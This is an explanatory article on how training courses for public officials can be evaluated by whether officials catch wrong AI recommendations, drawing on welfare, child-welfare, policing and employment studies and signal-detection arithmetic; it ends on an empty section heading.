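# Training public officials to judge AI recommendations: changed decisions or only familiarity with the tool

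## AI recommendations in public decisions and what training can change

An AI decision tool is software that gives a public official a score, ranking, match, draft or answer to use in deciding a case or policy. This output is an AI recommendation, which the official may follow, change or reject. Governments now train large numbers of officials to work with these tools. Most of the courses measure attendance, participants' confidence or their knowledge. A course could score well on all these measures and still leave officials no better at telling a sound recommendation from an unsound one.

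### From score to decision

In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a tool for screening applications for social assistance. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. Smart Check calculated a risk score for each application from 15 data points, including data on housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. Applications scoring above 0.56 were sent for investigation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's code and documentation.

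The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms, describes the rest of the route. Staff saw whether an application was labelled "research-worthy" and the data behind that result. An enforcement employee checked whether each application with the label deserved an investigation. If not, it went straight to the income department. If so, a second enforcement employee investigated and wrote an opinion, and an income department employee made the final decision. Applications without the label also went straight to the income department, though staff could use their own judgement to send one to enforcement.

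So nobody in Amsterdam lost a benefit because of a score alone. The first employee's choice still mattered, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Flags have had more serious consequences elsewhere. The Dutch tax authorities adopted a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013, and they both investigated the parents it selected and suspended their benefits, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

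An override is an official's decision to reject or change a recommendation. Officials have more room to change a graded recommendation than a yes-or-no label like Smart Check's. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, some British councils use a risk score to decide how much evidence a claimant must provide, from copies of documents for low scores to originals and perhaps a home visit for high ones. An official there who thought a high score was exaggerated could, in principle, ask for the originals but skip the visit.

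Risk scores are only one form of recommendation, and the others go wrong in different ways. A ranked list puts cases in order, such as the restaurants a food inspector should visit first. An error in the list is a case in the wrong place, which the inspector cannot detect by looking at that case alone. Face-matching software compares a photograph with stored images and returns the most likely candidates. The official then has to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and the person in the photograph may not be among the candidates.

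Large language models generate drafts and answers, such as a letter to a claimant or a reply to a question about the rules. A draft can be right in four paragraphs and wrong in the fifth. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, which makes the errors hard to detect. A bare score has nearly the opposite problem, because it contains so little to examine. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a legal professional who compared scores for the risk of reoffending with the assessments that probation officers and other experts used to give. The interviewee noted that a defence lawyer could cross-examine the experts, and wondered what the lawyer could do with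 a score.

An agency can also hide the recommendation from the official. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out risky requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An employee then approves or declines each request that the model refers. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee gets no risk rating, does not learn that a model made the referral, and also receives control cases mixed in with the risky ones. The entry lists "N/A" under "required training". That makes some sense, because an employee who never sees a score cannot defer to it, though any referral may still look like a hint. Training in how to judge recommendations matters where officials do see them, as they did in Amsterdam.

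### Ways of getting it wrong

Suppose Smart Check labels a woman's application research-worthy, mainly because the city's records show a second adult at her address. A letter in her file proves that he moved out months ago, so there is nothing to investigate and the label is wrong.

Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, for example when an enforcement employee opens a full investigation of an applicant who was wrongly labelled. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct recommendation, for example when the employee dismisses the label on an applicant who has concealed a savings account. A missing label is also a recommendation, so an income officer who grants an unlabelled application despite clear evidence of undeclared wages in the file has over-relied just as much.

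Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight relative to other evidence. An employee with this bias reads the letter about the man who moved out but still gives the label more weight. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what the official already believes, including stereotypes. An employee with this tendency accepts the label when the applicant has a foreign surname but looks for an innocent explanation when the surname is Dutch.

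Over-reliance and under-reliance describe single decisions, whereas automation bias and selective adherence are tendencies that may affect many decisions. One needless investigation is not enough to show which tendency caused it, if either did, since the employee may never have opened the file. The difference matters to course designers because general warnings about trusting computers seem unlikely to help an official who trusts the computer only in cases involving foreigners.

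None of these terms refers to how an official feels about the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as an action, distinct from trust, and note that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce workload or avoid risks. An employee can distrust Smart Check and still follow every label because the queue is long. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance by what people did. They adopt a demanding definition of the goal, appropriate reliance, which requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. An employee who blindly follows a tool that is right 98 times in 100 will have an excellent record without having that ability.

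All of this assumes that somebody knows which recommendations were right, which is often doubtful in live casework. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, and the city admitted that its way of labelling them was open to subjective interpretation. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP counts a referral as correct when the human decision maker goes on to refuse the payment. Employees who deferred to the model would therefore make it look more accurate than it is, which is a good reason to hide the score from them. A course designer, by contrast, can settle the right answers beforehand and include a planted error, meaning a deliberately wrong recommendation in a training or test case, to see who catches it.

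### Three things a course may teach

A course on Smart Check could teach staff to operate the software, including where the label appears, how to bring up the data behind it and how to record their decisions. This would build tool familiarity, which covers knowing how to work a tool, feeling confident with it and using it often. The course could instead teach AI literacy, which is general knowledge of how AI works, what it can do and how it fails. It could also teach staff to judge each recommendation they receive. Only this last aim directly concerns decision behaviour, which is what the official decides when a recommendation is right and when it is wrong.

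Familiarity is the easiest of these to mistake for success. Yu and colleagues distinguish adoption, a professional's voluntary and consistent use of a tool, from reliance, how often professionals replace their own first judgement with the tool's output. They interviewed 16 people from journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, and in every field some said they had warmed to AI tools with exposure. This may help adoption, but it doesn't show whether these people accept the right outputs.

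AI literacy comes closer to the skill officials need, but it isn't enough to judge an individual case. An enforcement employee might operate Smart Check fluently and have done well in a module on machine learning. She can explain that the model may well flag too many people, because more than half of the applications in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's old manual process flagged only about 7 percent of people. She also knows that false flags are common. In one set of Lighthouse's results for the first version of the model, about 40 percent of the flagged Dutch applicants and 33 percent of the flagged non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. But when the application with the second adult at the address arrives, she can't tell from what she has learned whether this flag is false. To find out, she has to ask what the flag is based on, suspect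 that an address record might be out of date, and look in the file for evidence that would settle the question. If she doesn't, she opens the investigation even though she understands how the model can go wrong.

She could also apply what she knows in a way that leads to more mistakes. If 35 of 100 flags are wrong, an employee who follows all of them makes 35 mistakes. An employee who knows that about a third of flags are wrong, but can't tell which, might reject 35 at random. On average, about 12 of those would be wrong and about 23 sound. The employee would still follow the other 23 or so wrong flags, making about 46 mistakes in total. General suspicion of the tool would prevent about 12 mistakes of over-reliance but add about 23 of under-reliance. This count treats a needless home visit and a missed unlawful payment as equally bad, which a city may well not.

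An official can also judge a recommendation well without knowing how the model works. A caseworker with twenty years' experience, for example, may see at once that an address record is out of date. Judging a recommendation depends heavily on knowledge of the casework, which a course about AI may not teach.

Course descriptions often leave it unclear whether a course teaches officials to judge a tool's output or only to operate the tool. According to the Algorithm Register, Amsterdam wrote work instructions to guard against too much trust in the model's output, and its employees took training in how to use the model's information in their work. That description could fit either a lesson in operating the software or an afternoon spent debating doubtful flags.

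### Kirkpatrick's levels and the problem of transfer

People who evaluate training usually sort their evidence into four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009) traces this scheme to four articles that Donald Kirkpatrick began publishing in a trainers' journal in 1959. The US Office of Personnel Management bases its evaluation field guide on the scheme, but notes on its *Training Evaluation* page that other sound models exist.

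Kirkpatrick Partners' *From Training to Impact Workshop Brochure* (2025) gives the current official wording of the four levels. Level 1, reaction, is whether participants find the training engaging and relevant to their jobs. Level 2, learning, is how far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. Level 3, behaviour, is how far they apply what they learned back at work. Level 4, results, is how far the training and the support around it produce the outcomes the organisation wanted.

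Transfer is the step between Level 2 and Level 3, in which people apply what they learned in a course to decisions at work. The Public Health Foundation, writing about disaster preparedness, describes Level 3 as the transfer of knowledge, skills and abilities from a training environment, such as an online classroom, to the field. Transfer can fail even after excellent learning. An employee who catches every planted error during the course knows that she is being tested. Back at her desk, she sees one label after another, most of them sound, and gets no warning when one is wrong.

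For a course on Smart Check, the usual kinds of evidence would reach these levels:

| Evidence | Level reached | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance list | None | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Satisfaction form | 1, reaction | The same |
| Self-rated confidence | 2, learning | Whether the official has reason to feel confident |
| Quiz on how the model works | 2, learning | Whether the official can judge a given flag |
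| Decisions on course cases, some with planted errors | 2, learning | Whether the skill carries over to work |
| Log of how often staff use the tool | 3, behaviour, if the course taught use | Whether their decisions improved |
| Decisions on real cases, checked against the right answer | 3, behaviour | Whether applicants and the city gained |
| Fewer needless investigations and fewer unlawful payments | 4, results | Whether the course was the cause |

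Kirkpatrick's levels help show how far a piece of evidence reaches, but the level number alone can mislead. Confidence officially counts as learning, so an agency can report success at Level 2 without testing anyone. Level 3, "behaviour", covers what people do at work, so a classroom test of decisions stays at Level 2, while a log of mouse clicks at the office may qualify for Level 3. The classroom test is still more informative about whether officials judge recommendations better. A count of overrides at work can also mislead, because a rise might mean that staff are catching more errors or that they are rejecting more good advice. At every level, evaluators have to separate the cases where the tool was right from those where it was wrong.

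Level 4 results are often the hardest evidence to interpret for a single course. Lighthouse reports that during Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance of finding an application that deserved investigation hardly changed. Someone evaluating the staff training by these results might have concluded that it failed, but Lighthouse suspects that the city had set the threshold for flagging applications too low, which training could not have fixed. The results are also disputed. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's own evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The city still abandoned Smart Check because it could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination.

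## Finding out which mistakes officials make with AI advice

A course that teaches officials to distrust an AI tool can reduce mistakes in one office and increase them in another. Suppose two offices use the same tool, which is right in 80 cases out of 100. Staff in the trusting office follow every recommendation and make 20 mistakes, all from over-reliance. Staff in the sceptical office reject 40 of the 80 correct recommendations and follow 2 of the 20 wrong ones, making 42 mistakes.

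Both offices then take the same course on how AI fails. Of the recommendations they used to follow, staff now reject half of the wrong ones, but also a tenth of the sound ones. The trusting office now makes 18 mistakes instead of 20. The sceptical office avoids one mistake but makes four new ones, so its total rises from 42 to 45.

Whoever commissions a course therefore needs to know which mistakes staff make now. Much of the evidence from officials themselves suggests that they do not defer to the computer, although people commonly assume they do.

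### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for deference in three survey experiments. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, while the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

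The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to believe. Following the score meant dismissing that teacher. Scores from consultants served as a comparison, because people who accept a number from a computer might accept the same number from anyone. On this test, participants would show automation bias if they followed the algorithm's scores more often than the consultants' scores.

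| Experiment | Participants | Followed algorithm | Followed consultants | Dismissed low scorer with Dutch name | Dismissed low scorer with Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Neither group of citizens followed the algorithm significantly more than they followed the consultants, and the civil servants followed it significantly less. Testing ordinary citizens is reasonable because parents and other lay people sit on Dutch school boards.

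These results are evidence against blind deference, but they don't establish that participants judged the advice well, because the task had no right answer. In every group, at least 77 percent dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, even though they had just read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. Someone who took that figure seriously might call this under-reliance. Participants also encountered the tool only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow as officials get used to systems that perform well.

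The name columns show the test of selective adherence, which covers only participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants). For about half of them, the low-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Citizens were more likely to follow the low score when the teacher was named El Amrani.

That finding is weaker than it looks. If names made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in either direction about 8 times in 100, or about 4 if we count only gaps in the predicted direction. Most of the gap also came from people who thought they were reading consultants' scores. They dismissed El Amrani 12.9 percent of the time and the Dutch teacher 6.2 percent. With the algorithm's scores, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The experiment therefore contains little direct evidence of the problem with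 AI recommendations, but it doesn't rule the problem out, because the difference between the two kinds of advice could itself be due to chance. A commissioner who relied on the university's summary, VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, would learn that the research found selective adherence to algorithms, but not that the civil servants showed no such pattern.

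### Did the benefits scandal change officials?

Civil servants were in fact less likely to dismiss El Amrani than a Dutch teacher with the same score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to a recent scandal that, in their view, had made officials more alert to discrimination and to the failings of algorithms. The Dutch tax authorities' risk model for childcare benefits took nationality into account and led to false accusations of fraud against many families. A parliamentary report on the scandal came out in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey opened on 2 February.

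Some evidence supports this. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But civil servants weren't randomly assigned to know about algorithms, and those who did may have been warier of them before the scandal too. The comparison also concerns distrust of algorithms and doesn't explain the result about names. Civil servants also spared El Amrani when the scores came from consultants, which could reflect a general alertness to discrimination or a wish to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss the second possibility and find a sincere reaction more plausible.

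The design can't show whether the scandal caused the difference, because too much else changed between the two experiments. The civil servants differed from the citizens in profession, and they were also older (55 on average, against 47), more educated and more often male. All of them saw the starkest version of the task, in which the teacher with the best written evaluation got the lowest score. The confidence intervals for the effect of the name don't overlap between the experiments, so the difference is probably real. To attribute it to the scandal, the researchers would have needed to test the same civil servants before and after it, or comparable officials in a country without such a scandal.

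A training course could easily use the scandal as its main example. If Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are right, a vivid case of discrimination may make officials more careful with minority claimants, at least for a while. It may also make them follow algorithms less in general, which would be a poor result in an office that already rejects good advice.

### Advice that matches the official's own view

Selective adherence can occur without ethnic stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied how police officers respond when an AI recommendation agrees or disagrees with their professional judgement. They gave 124 Dutch officers up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and collected 294 responses. In each scenario, a mock AI system predicted how the offenders would flee and recommended one of two places to block their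 escape. Interviews with other officers had established which place most police would choose, such as the one near the motorway for the cash-machine robbery.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, the average was 5.26 when the advice matched police judgement and 4.73 when it did not. Half of the experimental conditions added a one-sentence explanation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. With an explanation, the averages were 5.25 for matching advice and 4.98 for conflicting advice, but the overall effect of explanations was too small to distinguish from chance.

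Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already thought. The evidence is better for trusting than for following. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but the published analysis includes no direct test of whether they followed advice more often when it matched their own view. The scenarios also had no right answer, so an officer who went against the system may have been correcting it or ignoring good advice.

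The explanations also contained very little information. A sentence about what robbers usually do gives an officer nothing to check against the case. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) argues that an explanation should ideally help someone decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that its usefulness depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

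If officials accept only the advice they already agree with, the tool doesn't change their decisions. They make the same mistakes they would have made alone, and a course on over-reliance would address a problem they don't have.

### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see how officials act when a child may be in danger, which survey experiments can't show. In August 2016 the county began showing its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The workers decided whether to send each case for investigation. For the highest-risk cases the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker who wanted to close such a case needed a supervisor's approval.

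The fault fed wrong inputs into the model, often zeros in place of a history, so some of the scores on screen were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared the displayed and recalculated scores with workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals.

The workers took the tool into account but didn't follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 percent. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the label on screen, but 57 percent of those that carried it only because of the error.

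Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases scored between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the workers had picked the right families to investigate. Workers showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, except in the top band. De-Arteaga and colleagues also split the mandatory cases by race and neighbourhood poverty and found no sign that workers' readiness to follow the tool widened existing disparities.

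In this study, a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Many of the errors were small. Still, these were real decisions by trained staff, and the likely reasons for their success are useful to a course designer. Workers could still open the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not, and they had learned to read them before the tool existed. We don't know whether people hired later would catch as many errors.

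Other evidence also suggests that officials doing their own jobs defer less to AI than volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies without automation bias, all with experts doing tasks that fitted their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public.

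### Serving officials in recent studies

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of possible child maltreatment (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). Teams with access to a risk score reached a view before looking at it. Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view; they said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. When the score differed from their view, they usually explained it away. The score changed only two decisions, both from closing the case to pursuing it.

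The caseworkers had received three hours of training on the tool, and some of their objections were correct. They said the score missed recent events, and it did ignore the current report. Other objections were mistaken. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use them. Their beliefs about the tool's limits, right or wrong, gave them reasons to keep their original decision. The transcripts can't show how often that decision was the worse one.

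*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a Swedish study, comes closer to answering that question. Sweden's employment service uses an algorithm to recommend whether a jobseeker should search alone or enter a support programme. Because the booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, Rambjer could compare 892 caseworkers across 130,705 decisions. On average, they departed from the algorithm's recommendation 13.5 percent of the time.

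Rambjer looked at how many of the people left to search alone soon found work, since an office that aims its programmes at those most in need should leave out people who can find work without them. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better on this measure than the algorithm would have if it had left the same share of people to search alone. Departing from the algorithm's recommendations at the average rate also lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, though the effect at twelve months was no longer statistically significant. The algorithm itself classified only 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification.

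American judges show a similar pattern in bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A course that encouraged more overrides would probably do harm in either setting.

Some offices make good use of risk scores. In a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*) found that supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and that fewer reports of maltreatment followed. In a trial with child-protection workers, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) found that access to an algorithm cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent. Both trials measure the overall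 benefit of having the tool, so trainers cannot learn from them which recommendations staff still misjudge.

Five of these studies concern child protection or jobseekers, yet staff behaved quite differently from one office to the next, so a commissioner can't assume that staff in two offices make the same mistakes, even if they do similar work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

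### How to diagnose an office

Asking staff about their mistakes is a weak method, because people who defer to the tool out of habit may not realise that they do. In Snow's (2021) interviews with frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing*, most described combining the tool with their own judgement and few described deferring to it. It is better to examine past decisions, in roughly this order.

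1. **Draw a sample of past cases.** Include cases where officials followed the tool, cases where they overrode it, and cases the tool didn't flag. Overrides may be rare enough that the office has to sample extra ones and adjust the totals afterwards.

2. **Settle the right answer without the tool.** Remove the recommendation and the original decision from each file, and have two experienced reviewers decide the case separately on the evidence available at the time. Set aside cases on which they can't agree. Later outcomes help only in part. Rambjer, for instance, could see how jobseekers fared without a programme only if their caseworkers had left them without one.

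3. **Separate the cases where the tool was right from those where it was wrong.** Count how many wrong recommendations officials followed and how many sound ones they rejected. Researchers have formulas for combining such counts, but the two separate rates are enough to choose a course.

4. **Check what officials decide unaided.** Give some of the files, without the recommendation, to colleagues who do the same work. If they make the same mistakes just as often, the tool is probably not the cause, and training in the casework itself may help more.

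5. **Split the results by type of claimant.** Do this separately for sound and wrong recommendations, since an average can hide opposite problems.

In an invented example, an office uses a tool like Smart Check. Reviewers examine 500 flags and find that 300 are sound and 200 are wrong.

| Applicants | Wrong flags followed | Sound flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch surname | 40 of 100 | 60 of 150 |
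| Foreign surname | 85 of 100 | 9 of 150 |
| All | 125 of 200 | 69 of 300 |

The main problem is that staff treat the two groups of applicants differently. The bottom row suggests that the office trusts the tool too much, but a course on the dangers of automation could lead staff to reject more of the sound flags on applicants with Dutch surnames, and they already reject 40 percent of those. Before concluding that surnames explain the difference, the office should rule out differences in the files themselves, since the evidence against a wrong flag may be harder to find in some cases. It can do so by giving staff test files that are identical except for the surname.

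A modest sample would be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one in this table, but detecting a smaller gap takes far more cases. An office would need about 1,070 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one among Dutch citizens (8.6 against 12.3 percent). A small office that finds no difference between claimants may therefore still be treating them differently.

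### What override logs leave out

An override count can't replace a review of files, because it doesn't show whether staff were right to override. Many offices will be tempted to rely on it anyway, since the software may already record overrides. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and staff override it 10 times. They may have caught every error and made no mistakes, or they may have rejected 10 sound recommendations and followed all 10 wrong ones, making 20 mistakes.

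A log of overrides also omits the mistake that worries people most, which is following a wrong recommendation. It also doesn't show whether the recommendation influenced the decision. In Douglas County, a log would have counted every decision that matched the score as advice followed, even though the teams had decided before they looked at the score.

Officials' recorded reasons for departing from recommendations help a little in identifying their mistakes. Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason only when they departed from a recommendation of job search assistance, one of the kinds of support on offer. Rambjer had 3,161 such records, compared with the more than 17,000 total departures implied by the average departure rate. When caseworkers wrote that a jobseeker had a good chance of finding work, about 62 percent of these people found a job, compared with about 56 percent expected under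 random assignment. So the caseworkers' predictions had some value, even though their departures as a whole made the results worse. Rambjer suspects that caseworkers were often pursuing goals other than the algorithm's.

The Swedish results also differed between immigrants and natives, which a count of overrides would have missed. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted, and caseworkers offset this by placing more natives in programmes. Employment then fell among natives and stayed the same among immigrants, even though the correction looks sensible.

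## Measuring whether a course changed decisions

A course has improved decisions if officials afterwards reject more of the tool's wrong recommendations without rejecting many more of the right ones. An evaluator has to count both kinds of rejection, because an official could get a perfect result on the first count by rejecting every recommendation, or on the second by accepting every one, and still make poor decisions.

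### Counting rejections

The arithmetic is simplest for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to investigate an applicant, because rejecting a wrong recommendation then always gives the right decision. With three or more options, an official can reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so the evaluator has to check the final decision too.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
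| e | The tool's error rate | Wrong recommendations ÷ all recommendations |
| H | Share of wrong recommendations that officials reject | Over-reliance is 1 − H |
| F | Share of right recommendations that officials reject | Under-reliance is F |
| Accuracy | Share of decisions that are right | e·H + (1 − e)·(1 − F) |
| Override rate | Share of recommendations that officials reject | e·H + (1 − e)·F |

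H stands for "hit" and F for "false alarm". Suppose an office handles 100 cases with a tool that is wrong in 20 of them, and can send its officials on either of two courses. Course A makes them more suspicious of the tool in general, while Course B makes them better at spotting its errors.

| | Before training | After Course A | After Course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
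| Right recommendations rejected, of 80 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Overrides | 16 | 32 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| d′ (ability to tell good advice from bad) | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.81 |
| c (general reluctance to reject) | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Officials make eight more mistakes after Course A than before it. They catch 12 errors instead of 8, but they also reject 12 more right recommendations. A commissioner who looked only at errors caught would call the course a success, and the override count would look even better because it doubles.

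Before training, the officials are right in 80 cases, the same number the tool would have got right alone, because they correct eight of its errors but add eight of their own. After Course B they get six more cases right than the tool, and after Course A they get eight fewer.

Accuracy matters most to the people whose cases are being decided, but it can stay the same while officials' behaviour changes a great deal. An office that follows every recommendation also scores 80 percent here, and so does one that rejects 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 16 of the 80 right ones, although the two offices need very different courses.

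In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found the same thing with real people. They asked 290 participants to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, while others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence than those working alone to say the theme was present, so they made different kinds of errors. In a fraud office, this shift could mean more false accusations and fewer missed frauds, with no change in overall accuracy.

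### Separating skill from suspicion

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they give one of the two answers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

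Imagine that every recommendation leaves the official with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more of it on average, but the overlap is large, since some errors look fine and some sound advice looks odd. The official rejects any recommendation that arouses more suspicion than a personal limit. Two numbers then describe the official:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the difference between the average suspicion that wrong recommendations arouse and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. It measures the ability to tell good advice from bad, so an official with a d′ of 0 rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often. The second number, c, is the official's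 limit, the level of suspicion above which they reject, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It measures general reluctance to reject, and a negative value means that the official rejects readily.

Before training, z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 and c = (0.25 + 1.28) / 2, or about 0.77. Course A lowers c to 0.21 and d′ to 0.93, so officials become much readier to reject recommendations and slightly worse at choosing which ones to reject. Course B raises d′ to 1.81.

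Course B also lowers c, to 0.38, although the officials reject right recommendations no more often than before. Their limit hasn't moved, but wrong recommendations now arouse more suspicion, which shifts the halfway point from which c is measured. A fall in c is therefore a warning sign only when d′ has not risen, and an evaluator should always report H and F alongside c and d′.

The formulas give no finite result when an official catches every planted error or none, as often happens in short tests, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases. An official who rejects six planted errors out of six then gets an H of 6.5/7, or about 0.93. Even with the correction, six cases provide little information about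 one person, and the estimates are much more reliable for a whole group.

It also helps to check what each paper counts as a hit. Some researchers count accepting correct advice, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

### Why suspicion costs more as tools improve

The effect of a course on accuracy follows from the accuracy formula. Write ΔH and ΔF for the changes in H and F. The tool's error rate stays the same, so subtracting accuracy before the course from accuracy after it leaves

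change in accuracy = e·ΔH − (1 − e)·ΔF

Course A raises H by 0.20 and F by 0.15. When e is 0.20, the change is 0.20 × 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08, a loss of eight percentage points. The officials did worse overall because there were four times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, although their gain on the wrong ones was larger than their loss on the right ones.

If the same two courses had the same effects on H and F with other tools, accuracy would change as follows:

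| Tool's error rate | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.5 points | +15 points |
| 20% | −8 points | +6 points |
| 10% | −11.5 points | +3 points |
| 5% | −13.25 points | +1.5 points |

Course A helps only if the tool's error rate, e, is greater than ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF), which here is about 43 percent. Few agencies would keep a tool that was wrong that often. As the tool improves, officials have fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject by mistake, so the same increase in suspicion does more harm. An unchanged course that did some good with an agency's first tool could therefore do harm after an upgrade.

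The gain from Course B also shrinks as the tool improves. With a 5 percent error rate, its graduates would be right in 89 percent of cases, and the tool alone in 95 percent. Even good training may leave officials less accurate on average than the tool they are checking. The table probably makes both courses look better than they are at low error rates, because a better tool's errors may be harder to spot.

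This comparison treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Course A might still be worth having if following a wrong recommendation to stop someone's benefit does far more harm than ignoring a right one. With the tool that is wrong 20 percent of the time, officials who took the course catch 4 more errors per 100 cases but reject 12 more correct recommendations, so the course breaks even if a missed error is three times as bad as a rejected correct recommendation. With the tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time, a missed error would have to be about 14 times as bad.

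Signal detection theory also gives the best level of reluctance for officials with a given ability. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is

best c = ln((1 − e) / e) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the untrained officials, with d′ at 1.03 and a tool that errs 20 percent of the time, this comes to about 1.35. Their actual c is 0.77. They follow 60 percent of wrong recommendations, which sounds like a plain case of over-reliance, yet they would do slightly better by rejecting less. At the best level they would reject only about 20 percent of the wrong recommendations and 3 percent of the right ones, and their accuracy would rise from 80 to about 81.5 percent. The gain is small because the real trouble is their low d′, which no amount of trust or distrust can repair.

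### A training game that may have taught suspicion

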